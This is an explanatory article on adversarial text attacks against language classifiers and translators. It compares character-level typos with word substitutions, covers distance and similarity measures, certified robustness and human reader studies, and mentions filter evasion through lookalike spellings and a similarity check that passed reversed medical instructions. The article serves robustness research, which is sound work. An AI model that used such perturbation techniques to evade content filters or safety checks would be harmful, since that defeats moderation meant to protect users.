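# Visible typos versus minimal changes: what counts as an adversarial text

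## Adversarial examples, from images to text

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Most research concerns examples made by slightly altering an ordinary input that the model handles correctly, so that the model's answer changes while a person's would stay the same. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation. They first studied the effect closely in photographs, then in programs that process language, such as spam filters, review classifiers, translators and chatbots. With text, they had to consider a question they had mostly been able to avoid with photographs, which is whether the altered version must be almost indistinguishable from the original or whether one with visible misspellings also counts.

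In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the original input and $y$ its correct label, with $f(x) = y$. An altered input $x'$ is adversarial if it is close to $x$, if its correct label is still $y$, and if $f(x') \neq y$. Much of the disagreement about text concerns what "close" should mean. (A person can also write a deceptive input from scratch. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library for attacking language models, therefore reserves the narrower term "adversarial perturbation" for changes to benign inputs.)

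### The image results and the norm bound

In 2013 researchers reported that adding a faint, specially computed pattern to a photograph could change an image classifier's answer almost at will. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) recall the best-known case, an altered picture of a panda that still looks like a panda to people but that the classifier labels a gibbon with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the same altered picture often also fools classifiers with a different design or different training data.

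Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why tiny changes to an input can fool a classifier. A simple classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input number by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift pushes the total in the same direction. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$. For 100,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, the total moves by 7, although no single input has moved by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its shifts mostly cancel. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and showed that it did.

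To state how small a change must be, researchers cap the distance between the two pictures:

$$\|x' - x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

The sum runs over all the pixel values, $\varepsilon$ is the cap, and $p$ determines how the change is measured. With $p = 2$, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels change slightly. As $p$ goes to infinity, it gives the largest change to any one value, so every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. By convention, $p = 0$ means the number of pixels that differ.

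There was a decent argument for treating such a bound as a stand-in for human perception. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, and there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to a difference that the camera or file format would have discarded. In Goodfellow and colleagues' demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, the cap matched the size of the smallest bit of the image encoding. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made another classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. They described these norms as reasonable but imperfect approximations of perceived distance.

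Even the early image work, however, did not always require changes to be invisible. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white. They justified this on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The norm bound therefore already served two purposes, keeping the change hard to see and keeping the content readable. In images the two mostly go together, which is perhaps why few people felt a need to separate them.

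The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no choice of $p$ made the pixel $p$-norm match human judgements of how much a picture had changed. The study also surveyed 32 widely cited papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had. The convention has lasted. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by a very small norm, and *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, describes robustness within norm bounds as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

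### What changes when the input is text

Text has no equivalent of the faint pattern that can be added to an image. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but the smallest possible edit to a text adds, drops or replaces a whole character. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, and ask what an adversarial example in text could then be. A few edits are invisible on screen, such as replacing a Latin *a* with a Cyrillic *а*, which looks identical but has a different character code.

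Language models represent each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can make small changes to those numbers as if they were pixels. But the result usually corresponds to no word, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. The attacker then has to use the nearest real word, which may not be very near. When Xu and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on classifiers of restaurant and film reviews, the output tended towards incoherence.

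A small edit to a text can also change its meaning. Changing one letter turns "The kitchen is now open" into "The kitchen is not open", and a system that changes its answer is right to do so. Xu and colleagues therefore set four requirements for adversarial text, where image researchers had used two. In both fields, the altered input must fool the model and resemble the original. An altered text must also read fluently and keep its correct label. A picture that resembles the original keeps its label more or less automatically. Xu and colleagues observe that without the label requirement, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, since one could replace "amazing" with "awful".

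Researchers therefore needed a substitute for invisibility. According to the survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), they usually require the altered sentence to keep its meaning, even if a reader notices the change. Some researchers instead stay closer to the rule for images and cap the edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

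### Characters, words and sentences

The standard way to classify attacks on text is by whether they change characters, words or sentences, and *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) still uses this division. The complaint "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" can serve as the original text.

| Level | Altered text | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The soup was cold and the waiter ingored us. | Two letters trade places |
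| Word | The soup was chilly and the waiter ignored us. | A near-synonym replaces one word |
| Sentence | The waiter ignored us, and our soup came cold. | The same complaint in a new order and wording |

At the sentence level an attacker may also add distracting material, such as a remark about the opening hours.

The typo is the easiest of these changes to spot, and it leaves the least doubt about what the writer meant. The synonym is the hardest to spot without the original, but it leaves the most doubt, because a reader might wonder whether chilly soup is quite as bad as cold soup. The TextAttack guide similarly divides attacks into those that aim for a text that looks similar to the original and those that aim for one that means the same.

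*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) tested character and word changes on small classifiers, with full access to the models' inner workings. It used the gradient (the rate at which the model's error grows with each possible change) to pick the most damaging edits. In a news item about the centenary of the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of items, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer. In a test with 600 news items, half of them altered, the edits hardly affected people. Crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

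Word changes needed much tighter rules to keep the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if its embedding was close to that of the original word and it had the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under those rules, one or two replacements fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The character and word experiments used different models and data, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests why character edits appealed to attackers. The character edits were restricted too, since the program could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, such as "now" into "not".

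### How a typo reaches the model

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) cites psychological studies in which people understand misspelled text with little effort, sometimes without noticing the errors. Readers may therefore miss a change even when it is visible.

Most current language models receive text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces, which come from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number that the model uses to look up an embedding. Byte-pair encoding, the most widely used method for building the vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token, while rare strings remain split into several.

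A misspelling is usually a rare string. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, list what happens when the last two letters of "doctor" trade places. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, has one token for the correct word and splits "doctro" into *doct* and *ro*; that of Llama-3.2, a Meta model, produces *do*, *ct* and *ro*. The fragments can be misleading in themselves. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) the example is "young", a single token, whose misspelling "youneg" becomes *you* and *neg*. They can also be nearly unknown to the model: *LiteToken* (2026) gives the case of "asssembly", which leaves the fragment *sembly*, a token so rare that training may have taught the model little about it. Nothing in a token's number records its spelling, so the model has to learn from data that *doct* followed by *ro*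 probably means a physician. (A very common typo such as "teh" may earn a token of its own, if the tokenizer's training text contains enough of them.)

Models do learn to do much of this repair, though Llama2-7B, an older Meta model, copes far better with unfamiliar splits of a correctly spelled word than with a wrong letter. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are single tokens for this model and split them into two to five pieces without changing any letters. They then checked at each layer whether the model's internal state at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the whole word. At the best layer, it was for more than 80% of words. When they instead introduced a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the figure fell to about 40%.

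Other evidence also suggests that the cutting of words into fragments is only part of the explanation. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and gave them simple questions with and without errors. One model used a byte-level tokenizer, which never breaks a word into unfamiliar fragments because it treats every character separately. On English typos it lost 17% of its accuracy, against an average of 15% for all fourteen, a negligible difference in a test of only 40 basic questions. Its advantage appeared mainly in the other languages, where it lost 18% across all kinds of errors, against an average of 21%. The news classifier fooled by "mooP" also worked on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a single stray symbol could move a word a long way in such a model's internal representation. After "past" was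 changed to "pas!t", its nearest neighbours were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor".

### The question in dispute

On the stricter view, an altered text should stay close to the original and not make a reader suspect tampering, as with the panda image. A visible typo then looks like a weak attack because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a spelling checker might catch it before the text reaches the model. On the broader view, misspelled text is part of what language systems receive, and a model's errors on it matter whether or not anyone tried to hide the change.

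Ordinary users make such errors because they are hurried or careless, or because they do not know the spelling, and they want the system to understand them. Others misspell on purpose to get a message past a filter while keeping it readable to people. Sperduti and Moreo describe how people evade content moderation and spam detection with spellings that look like the original word, such as "cl0sed". This practice is older than the image results. Ebrahimi and colleagues trace research on attacks against spam classifiers back to 2004, and cite a 2017 finding that spaces or dots between letters could drastically change the toxicity score from Perspective, a Google service that rates comments. The two groups are not perfectly distinct, since people also write "woooow" on purpose without trying to deceive anyone.

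Ordinary writers and attackers can make the same misspelling, but an attacker can choose where to put it. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested the effect of this choice on BERT, an early Google language model, using film reviews. BERT classified 92.9% of the unaltered sentences correctly. One typo in a randomly chosen word lowered its accuracy to 86.1%, and one typo in the word that most influenced the classification lowered it to 69.0%.

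## How the size of a change to a text is measured

Researchers who limit the size of a change to a text use the same form of limit as for images. They choose a distance $\mathcal{G}$ between the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$, and require that $\mathcal{G}(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, call this a proxy distance because it stands in for how noticeable the change is, which is hard to measure in text. Candidates for $\mathcal{G}$ are based on the number of edited characters or words, the difference in meaning, or whether the altered text still reads as good English.

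Changing one letter of "The drug is now safe" gives "The drug is not safe", which reverses the meaning. Swapping two pairs of letters instead gives "The durg is now saef", which looks careless, but a reader can still understand that the drug is safe. A robustness test should accept the misspelled sentence and reject the reversed one, but by most of the usual measures the reversed sentence is the smaller change.

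### Counting characters and words

Edit distance has an exact definition that works through two texts from left to right. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, write it as a recursion:

$$d(S,S') = \begin{cases} |S| & \text{if } S' \text{ is empty} \\ |S'| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty} \\ d(S_{2:},\,S'_{2:}) & \text{if the first characters match} \\ 1+\min\{d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:},S'),\; d(S,S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

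Here $|S|$ is the number of characters in $S$, and $S_{2:}$ is $S$ without its first character. Matching characters add nothing to the distance. Where the characters differ, the formula adds one edit to the smallest distance that remains after a substitution, a deletion or an insertion. For "now" and "not", the *n* and the *o* match, and replacing the *w* with a *t* takes one edit, so the distance is 1. For "drug" and "durg", the *d* matches, but turning "rug" into "urg" takes at least two edits, so the distance is 2. The two typos together therefore take 4 edits.

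Dividing the edit distance by the length of the text gives a relative edit distance. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), a study of attacks on misinformation detectors, divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. The study acknowledges that this score ignores what words mean, but uses it because it suits lookalike changes such as "call" to "ca||". Word modification rate counts changed words instead of characters.

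| Measure | "The drug is not safe" | "The durg is now saef" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 | 4 |
| Edit distance, counting a swap of neighbours as one edit | 1 | 2 |
| Relative edit distance (20 characters) | 5% | 20% |
| Word modification rate (5 words) | 20% | 40% |

All four measures put the reversed sentence closer to the original, but they differ in how they count other changes. Replacing "safe" with "harmless" takes six character edits but changes only one word, so a character limit favours typos over synonyms. A word limit counts a single wrong letter the same as a completely different word.

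The same number of edits changes a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed their attack, Charmer, up to 10 character edits on most datasets and 20 on news items, which are up to 844 characters long. Ten edits would equal half the length of the drug sentence. A limit set as a percentage of the text's length adjusts for this, but it also lets an attacker concentrate the changes in one place. Five per cent of an 844-character article is 42 characters, enough to rewrite the sentence that matters most. Word limits vary just as widely. Xu and colleagues compared attacks using limits of one to seven words for two of them, and 10% to 100% of the maximum text length for another.

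### Comparing meanings

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers, and researchers compare two such lists $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Many attacks that replace words discard any altered text whose cosine with the original falls below a threshold. The cosine is meant to reflect similarity in meaning, but in practice it often reflects similarity in wording, so it may not solve the problem in the drug example.

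*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits a check that an AI agent system used to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check accepted any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60. In an instruction about patients with chest tightness, changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.9608. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Frias points out that reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. Similarly, in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

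*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that similarity is usually defined mainly by topic. By that definition, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are similar because both are about the colour of a horse.

The results depend heavily on the encoder, however. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 encoders on 1,000 sentences, each altered in six ways, including a synonym, a typo and a negation. Most encoders trained on a broad mixture of sentence pairs rated the negated sentence as closer to the original than the one with a synonym. Encoders trained on questions and answers rated a typo as a larger change than a synonym. Encoders trained on examples of contradiction generally rated negation as a large change, and some of the largest models rated typos as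 close to the original as synonyms. Frias, too, found that the best two of nine encoder set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons when the amount of shared wording was equal, though these tests had only ten pairs for each condition. Many encoders would probably still rate the reversed drug sentence as closer to the original than the misspelled one.

The choice of measure can also decide which attack appears to change a text less. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested attacks on BERT with news items. DeepWordBug, which makes typos, needed 11.75 character edits on average, while BAE, which replaces words, needed 15.07. But BAE's changes scored higher on cosine similarity, at 0.97 against 0.78. (BAE succeeded on only 17% of the items, against 61% for DeepWordBug, so the averages cover different texts.) Charmer, which also edits characters, averaged 3.68 edits and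 a cosine similarity of 0.95, so typos do not always score badly on meaning.

### Checking fluency

Other measures score how ordinary the altered text looks on its own. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the words of a text are, on average, to a language model. If the model gives a text $s$ of $n$ tokens the probability $P(s)$, the perplexity is $P(s)^{-1/n}$. Xu and colleagues used a related score, the logarithm of the probability divided by $((5+|s|)/6)^{0.8}$ so that long texts would not be penalized for their length, and compared it before and after an attack. They had first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated word salad as very acceptable.

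Counting errors with a grammar checker is simpler and easier to interpret. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, on the original and altered texts and counted the errors in each. TextFooler, a widely used attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, added errors to half of the texts it altered.

Fluency measures again give the wrong sentence a better score in the drug example. "The drug is not safe" is correct English, while "The durg is now saef" contains two misspellings that would raise both the perplexity and the error count. These measures are useful if an attacker must avoid suspicion, but they don't measure whether the meaning stayed the same.

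### Weighing the source against the translation

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed a criterion that needs no fixed limit on the size of a change. They studied machine translation, where an attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of its translation, so they measured how much the meaning changed in each.

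Let $s_{src}$ be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let $y$ be a correct translation of the original, $y_M$ the system's translation of the original, and $y'_M$ its translation of the altered sentence. The relative damage to the translation is

$$d_{tgt} = \frac{s_{tgt}(y, y_M) - s_{tgt}(y, y'_M)}{s_{tgt}(y, y_M)}$$

where $s_{tgt}$ is the similarity between two translations, and $d_{tgt}$ is 0 if the translation did not get worse. The attack succeeds if $s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1$. This is the same as $d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}$, meaning that the translation has lost more than the source has. If the source keeps 0.9 of its meaning and the translation loses 0.3, the total is 1.2 and the attack counts.

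The similarity can come from human ratings or from an automatic score. Michel and colleagues mostly used chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two texts share. On altered French sentences it had a correlation of 0.586 with human ratings, against 0.415 for BLEU, a common score based on shared runs of words. They then changed three words per sentence in three different ways. These are the results for French to English with an older recurrent network, on a scale where an attack must total more than 100:

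| Permitted change | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word for any other | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| A word with a similar embedding | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| Swapped letters inside a word | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

Only the letter swaps consistently exceeded the threshold across languages and models, so by this criterion visible typos were the best kind of attack Michel and colleagues tried. Part of the typos' advantage may come from chrF, which rewards shared letters. When Michel and colleagues measured the change to the source with METEOR, a score that recognises synonyms, replacing words with ones that have similar embeddings did better than typos in German and Czech, though not in French.

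The criterion depends on how well its similarity score tracks meaning. chrF rates the reversed drug sentence as closer to the original (about 0.74) than the misspelled one (about 0.55). Suppose a system correctly translates the original into French as "Le médicament est maintenant sûr" and the reversed sentence as "Le médicament n'est pas sûr". The two French sentences share few long runs of characters, so the measured damage is about 0.5. The total is above 1, so the criterion counts the attack as a success even though the system made no mistake. With human ratings, the source and the translation would lose about the same amount of meaning, so the total would be about 1 and the attack would not count.

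The automatic score can also miss real damage. In one of Michel and colleagues' examples, two typos were added to a French sentence about July 1969 and the translation lost the month, but chrF showed no damage.

### The case for a size limit

One reason to keep a limit despite these faults is that attack success rates are hard to compare when each attacker follows different rules. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an earlier team had for GeneticAttack, another synonym attack. Morris and colleagues noticed that TextFooler used a looser cosine threshold for replacement words, 0.5 compared with GeneticAttack's 0.75. When they gave both attacks the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search method was more successful. They also found that tightening TextFooler's constraints to match human judgements of meaning reduced its success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

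Comparable scores require a common limit on the size of the change, but that is not enough. Raina and colleagues divided a film-review classifier's internal scores by a constant, which made it extremely confident without changing any of its answers. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 20.1% to 65.6% because the attack could no longer find edits that lowered the classifier's confidence. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers restored sensible confidence levels.

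Limits in different units are not comparable either. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) compared a guarantee that allows insertions and deletions with an older one that allows only replacements. On short news items, both typically covered two edits, but one set of permitted texts was about 2.5 times as large as the other. The paper therefore also compared the number of texts each guarantee covered.

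A second argument is that a small change usually leaves the correct label unchanged, though this depends on the task. Changing one letter rarely turns a sports report into a business report, but it can reverse a statement about a drug. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' formal definition counts any text within the limit that changes the model's answer as adversarial, so a model that correctly changed its answer after such a reversal would be counted as failing. Other researchers add rules to guard against this, such as the HotFlip attack's ban on turning one vocabulary word into another. Keeping the meaning does not always keep the label, either. Morris and colleagues describe a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Xu and colleagues concluded that only people can check the label.

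Training on invalid examples can also make a model worse. Michel and colleagues trained a French translation system only on altered sentences paired with the original translations. With unrestricted word changes, its chrF on ordinary text fell from 55.67 to 53.39, probably because many of the translations no longer matched the altered sentences. With letter swaps, it fell only to 55.60.

The stronger argument for a limit concerns proof. Without a limit, there are infinitely many altered texts and no test can cover them all. With a limit of $k$ edits, the set is finite, although it grows quickly as $k$ increases. For a 20-character sentence in lower-case letters and spaces, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' upper bound gives 1,148 texts within one edit and about 3 trillion within four, the number of edits in the misspelled drug sentence. Trying them all soon becomes impractical, so researchers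 look for guarantees that cover the whole set at once.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate the most that one edit can change a classifier's scores. If the correct class leads by 5 points and one edit can shrink that lead by at most 2, two edits cannot change the answer. Their method, LipsLev, runs the classifier only once per text. Their classifier was provably correct after any single edit for 38.80% of news items, and after any two edits for 13.93%. The first figure applies to typos with one wrong, missing or extra letter. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits, so the second figure applies. The method works only for convolutional classifiers, which are much simpler than current language models.

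Huang and colleagues' method works with larger models and counts whole words as edits. It deletes each word at random with a probability $p$ of 80% to 95%, classifies thousands of the remaining fragments and takes a vote. A few altered words seldom survive the deletions, so they can shift the vote only so far. If the leading class has a share $\mu_1$ of the vote and the runner-up $\mu_2$, the answer is safe for

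$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

word edits. With $p = 0.9$ and a vote of 95% to 5%, $r$ is 5. The sampling makes this a guarantee with 95% confidence, not a certainty. For film reviews averaging 231 words, the typical guarantee covered two edits.

A proof of this kind shows only that the label stays the same, but sometimes the label should change. A guarantee covering one-word edits to "The drug is now safe" would require the classifier to give "The drug is not safe" the same label. Huang and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to single words may explain why their method reduced accuracy most on film reviews, from 93.47% to 88.26%.

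Small changes help diagnose a model's errors. If changing one or two letters changes a model's answer but not how a person reads the text, the model is responding to something the person is not. The cause is also easier to locate in such a small edit than in a rewritten paragraph. Charmer fooled BERT on every film-review sentence that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 1.47 edits.

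But Michel and colleagues argue that the failure is a fault because the text's meaning has not changed, and an obvious typo can leave the meaning unchanged. A size limit can also hide the opposite fault, where the meaning changes but the answer does not. A model that ignored the word "not" would give the reversed drug sentence its old answer, and a test that looks only for changed answers within one edit would count this as robustness.

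## Whether readers notice the change and still get the meaning

Cosine scores and grammar checkers stand in for judgements that people can make directly, and several teams have asked readers to judge altered texts. Researchers often conflate three questions in these studies, although a text can pass one test and fail another. The first is whether readers notice a change. The second is naturalness, meaning whether the text looks as if a person wrote it. The third is validity, meaning whether readers would still give the altered text its original meaning and correct label.

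| Original | Altered text | Would a reader notice? | Could a person have written it? | Does the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is now safe. | The drug is not safe. | No | Yes | No |
| The drug is now safe. | The durg is now saef. | Yes | Yes, in a hurry | Yes |
| Great character interaction. | Gargantuan character interaction. | Yes | Probably not | More or less |
| The drug is now safe. | The same, with a Cyrillic *а* in "safe" | No | Yes | Yes |

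"Gargantuan character interaction" is a real output of the TextFooler attack. Morris and colleagues give it as an example of a suspicious text.

Morris and colleagues divide the rules that attackers follow into four kinds, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as an example. A semantics rule requires the meaning to stay the same, so it forbids "a winter's day". A grammaticality rule forbids "Shall I compares thee". An overlap rule limits how many characters may differ, which excludes heavy respelling such as "5umm3r's". A non-suspicion rule requires the text to look unmodified, which excludes "Am I gonna compare thee" because nobody wrote "gonna" in Shakespeare's time. They also point out that what looks suspicious depends on the setting, since a sentence could pass in a kindergartner's homework and stand out in an academic paper.

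### Whether the meaning survives a change of words

Attackers who replace whole words usually want the result to read like ordinary text and keep its meaning. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing crowd workers the original and altered reviews side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asking whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set the threshold at an average of 4, or "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. In one of the failures, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

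The wording of the question seems to matter a good deal. Earlier studies asked people how similar two texts were, but Morris and colleagues found that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Many sentence encoders have the same bias. Even with the clearer question, on average only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer.

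Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that would satisfy the raters. They settled on a cosine of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, a cosine of at least 0.98 between the whole texts, and no new grammar errors. With these limits, the ratings rose to 4.06 and 4.18 on two sets of film reviews and to 3.94, just under the target rating, on reviews of businesses. The limits also cut the attack's success rate on five datasets from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Most of the fall came from the rule on replacement words, since dropping only that rule raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%.

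Such strict limits probably discard some harmless changes, since a faithful rewording can easily score below 0.98. The 5% to 15% range may therefore understate how often a harmless synonym could fool these classifiers. But the original 85% to 95% range is hard to accept as a measure of their weakness, because readers on average did not agree that the texts kept their meaning.

Xu and colleagues asked readers about paraphrase, naturalness and sentiment separately, using short reviews of businesses, and got quite different answers to each. At the strongest attack setting, readers found 74% of TextFooler's altered reviews natural, about the same as for unaltered reviews (72%), so a test of fluency alone would have passed many of them. But readers judged 21% of the altered reviews to have the opposite sentiment to the original label, against 6% of the unaltered ones. Xu and colleagues describe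 this as a kind of cheating, because the attack fools the classifier by changing what the review says. The percentages are rough because there were only 50 altered reviews for each attack and setting.

The largest of these studies of readers is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They recruited 378 adults to judge more than 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some unaltered and the rest altered by nine word-level attacks. Participants first labelled each text positive or negative without seeing the original. They gave the correct label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, where guessing between the two labels would give about 50%.

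Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers labeled the text correctly. It did affect how clear the text seemed and whether readers suspected that a computer had altered it. For word changes in short reviews, a cap on the word modification rate may make an attack harder to notice but do little to help readers label the text correctly.

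Edits that people make for their own reasons may be more likely to preserve the meaning. The 2025 study *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* examined 210 cases in which a real-world edit to a passage changed a reading-comprehension model's answer from right to wrong. Human annotators judged that a reader could still find the correct answer in 86% of these cases. This figure is not comparable with the 71.86% for altered reviews, because that task was sentiment labelling.

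### Whether the text looks human

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether each text was "written by a human" or "computer-altered". Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. Morris and colleagues had earlier found similar results with TextFooler on film reviews, where judges thought a computer had altered 570 of 1,000 altered texts and 186 of 1,000 originals. After Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on the changes, judges could tell the two kinds apart only 58.8% of the time, not much better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

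So about a fifth of ordinary reviews look suspicious to people who have been told to watch for tampering. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that an attack should match that rate to count as natural, and none of the nine attacks came close.

| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of computer alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
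| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Readers suspected BAE's texts less often than Kuleshov's but mislabelled BAE's far more often. An attacker choosing between the two would have to accept either somewhat more suspicion from readers or the loss of most of the meaning. FGA does reasonably well on both measures, although readers still suspected nearly half of its texts.

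Readers were generally more suspicious of texts they found less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Many readers apparently sensed that something was wrong without being able to locate it. They picked out 45.28% of the altered words in the texts they suspected, and 52.38% in a separate set of texts where the researchers told them how many words to look for.

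Xu and colleagues' raters found most of TextFooler's reviews natural, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected a computer's involvement in 61.5% of the texts from the same attack. The studies used different reviews and classifiers, but they also asked different questions, and a sentence can read smoothly and still seem suspicious to someone looking for signs of a computer.

### Why the study left out typos

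Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only word-level attacks. They say they chose these for validity and naturalness, since people easily detect character-level changes and spelling and grammar checkers can reverse them. They cite earlier work for these claims and did not test them.

Leaving out typos is reasonable in their setting. They have in mind fake news and phishing emails, which must get past a filter and then convince the reader, and misspellings make a news report or a message from a bank less convincing. They also wanted to compare attacks of one kind, and adding typos would have lengthened an already long questionnaire.

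Leaving typos out of the study assumes that they make poor adversarial texts, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Dyrmishi and colleagues define naturalness as the perception that a human produced the text, and people often make typos, so a reader who notices "saef" need not suspect a computer. The questionnaire also described a computer-altered text as one in which a program had replaced some words with others. No participant saw a review with two swapped letters, but a participant who had seen one might well have ticked "written by a human".

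Readers suspected six in ten of the texts produced by the attacks that the study did test, so if typos are excluded for being easy to detect, most of those attacks should be too. The limited evidence on validity favours typos. In the HotFlip test described earlier, character changes lowered crowd workers' accuracy on news items by less than two percentage points, while word changes lowered it by about 17 points on reviews. The tasks and readers differed, so a direct comparison is needed to settle the question.

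The point about spelling checkers concerns what a defence can do before the text reaches the model, so it would hold even if no reader noticed the typos.

### Whether readers notice misspellings

Research on proofreading gives some support to Dyrmishi and colleagues' premise. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find spelling mistakes more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, because they can spot a misspelling without working out how several words fit together.

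But most readers, unlike proofreaders, are not looking for mistakes. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, asked 211 Danish high school students to skim two texts for meaning and underline any errors they saw. The students caught 54% of all errors, 33% of the misspellings and 71% of the word order errors. The study was not designed to compare these categories, and the errors differed in other ways, such as where they came in a sentence. Students who said language errors annoyed them caught more.

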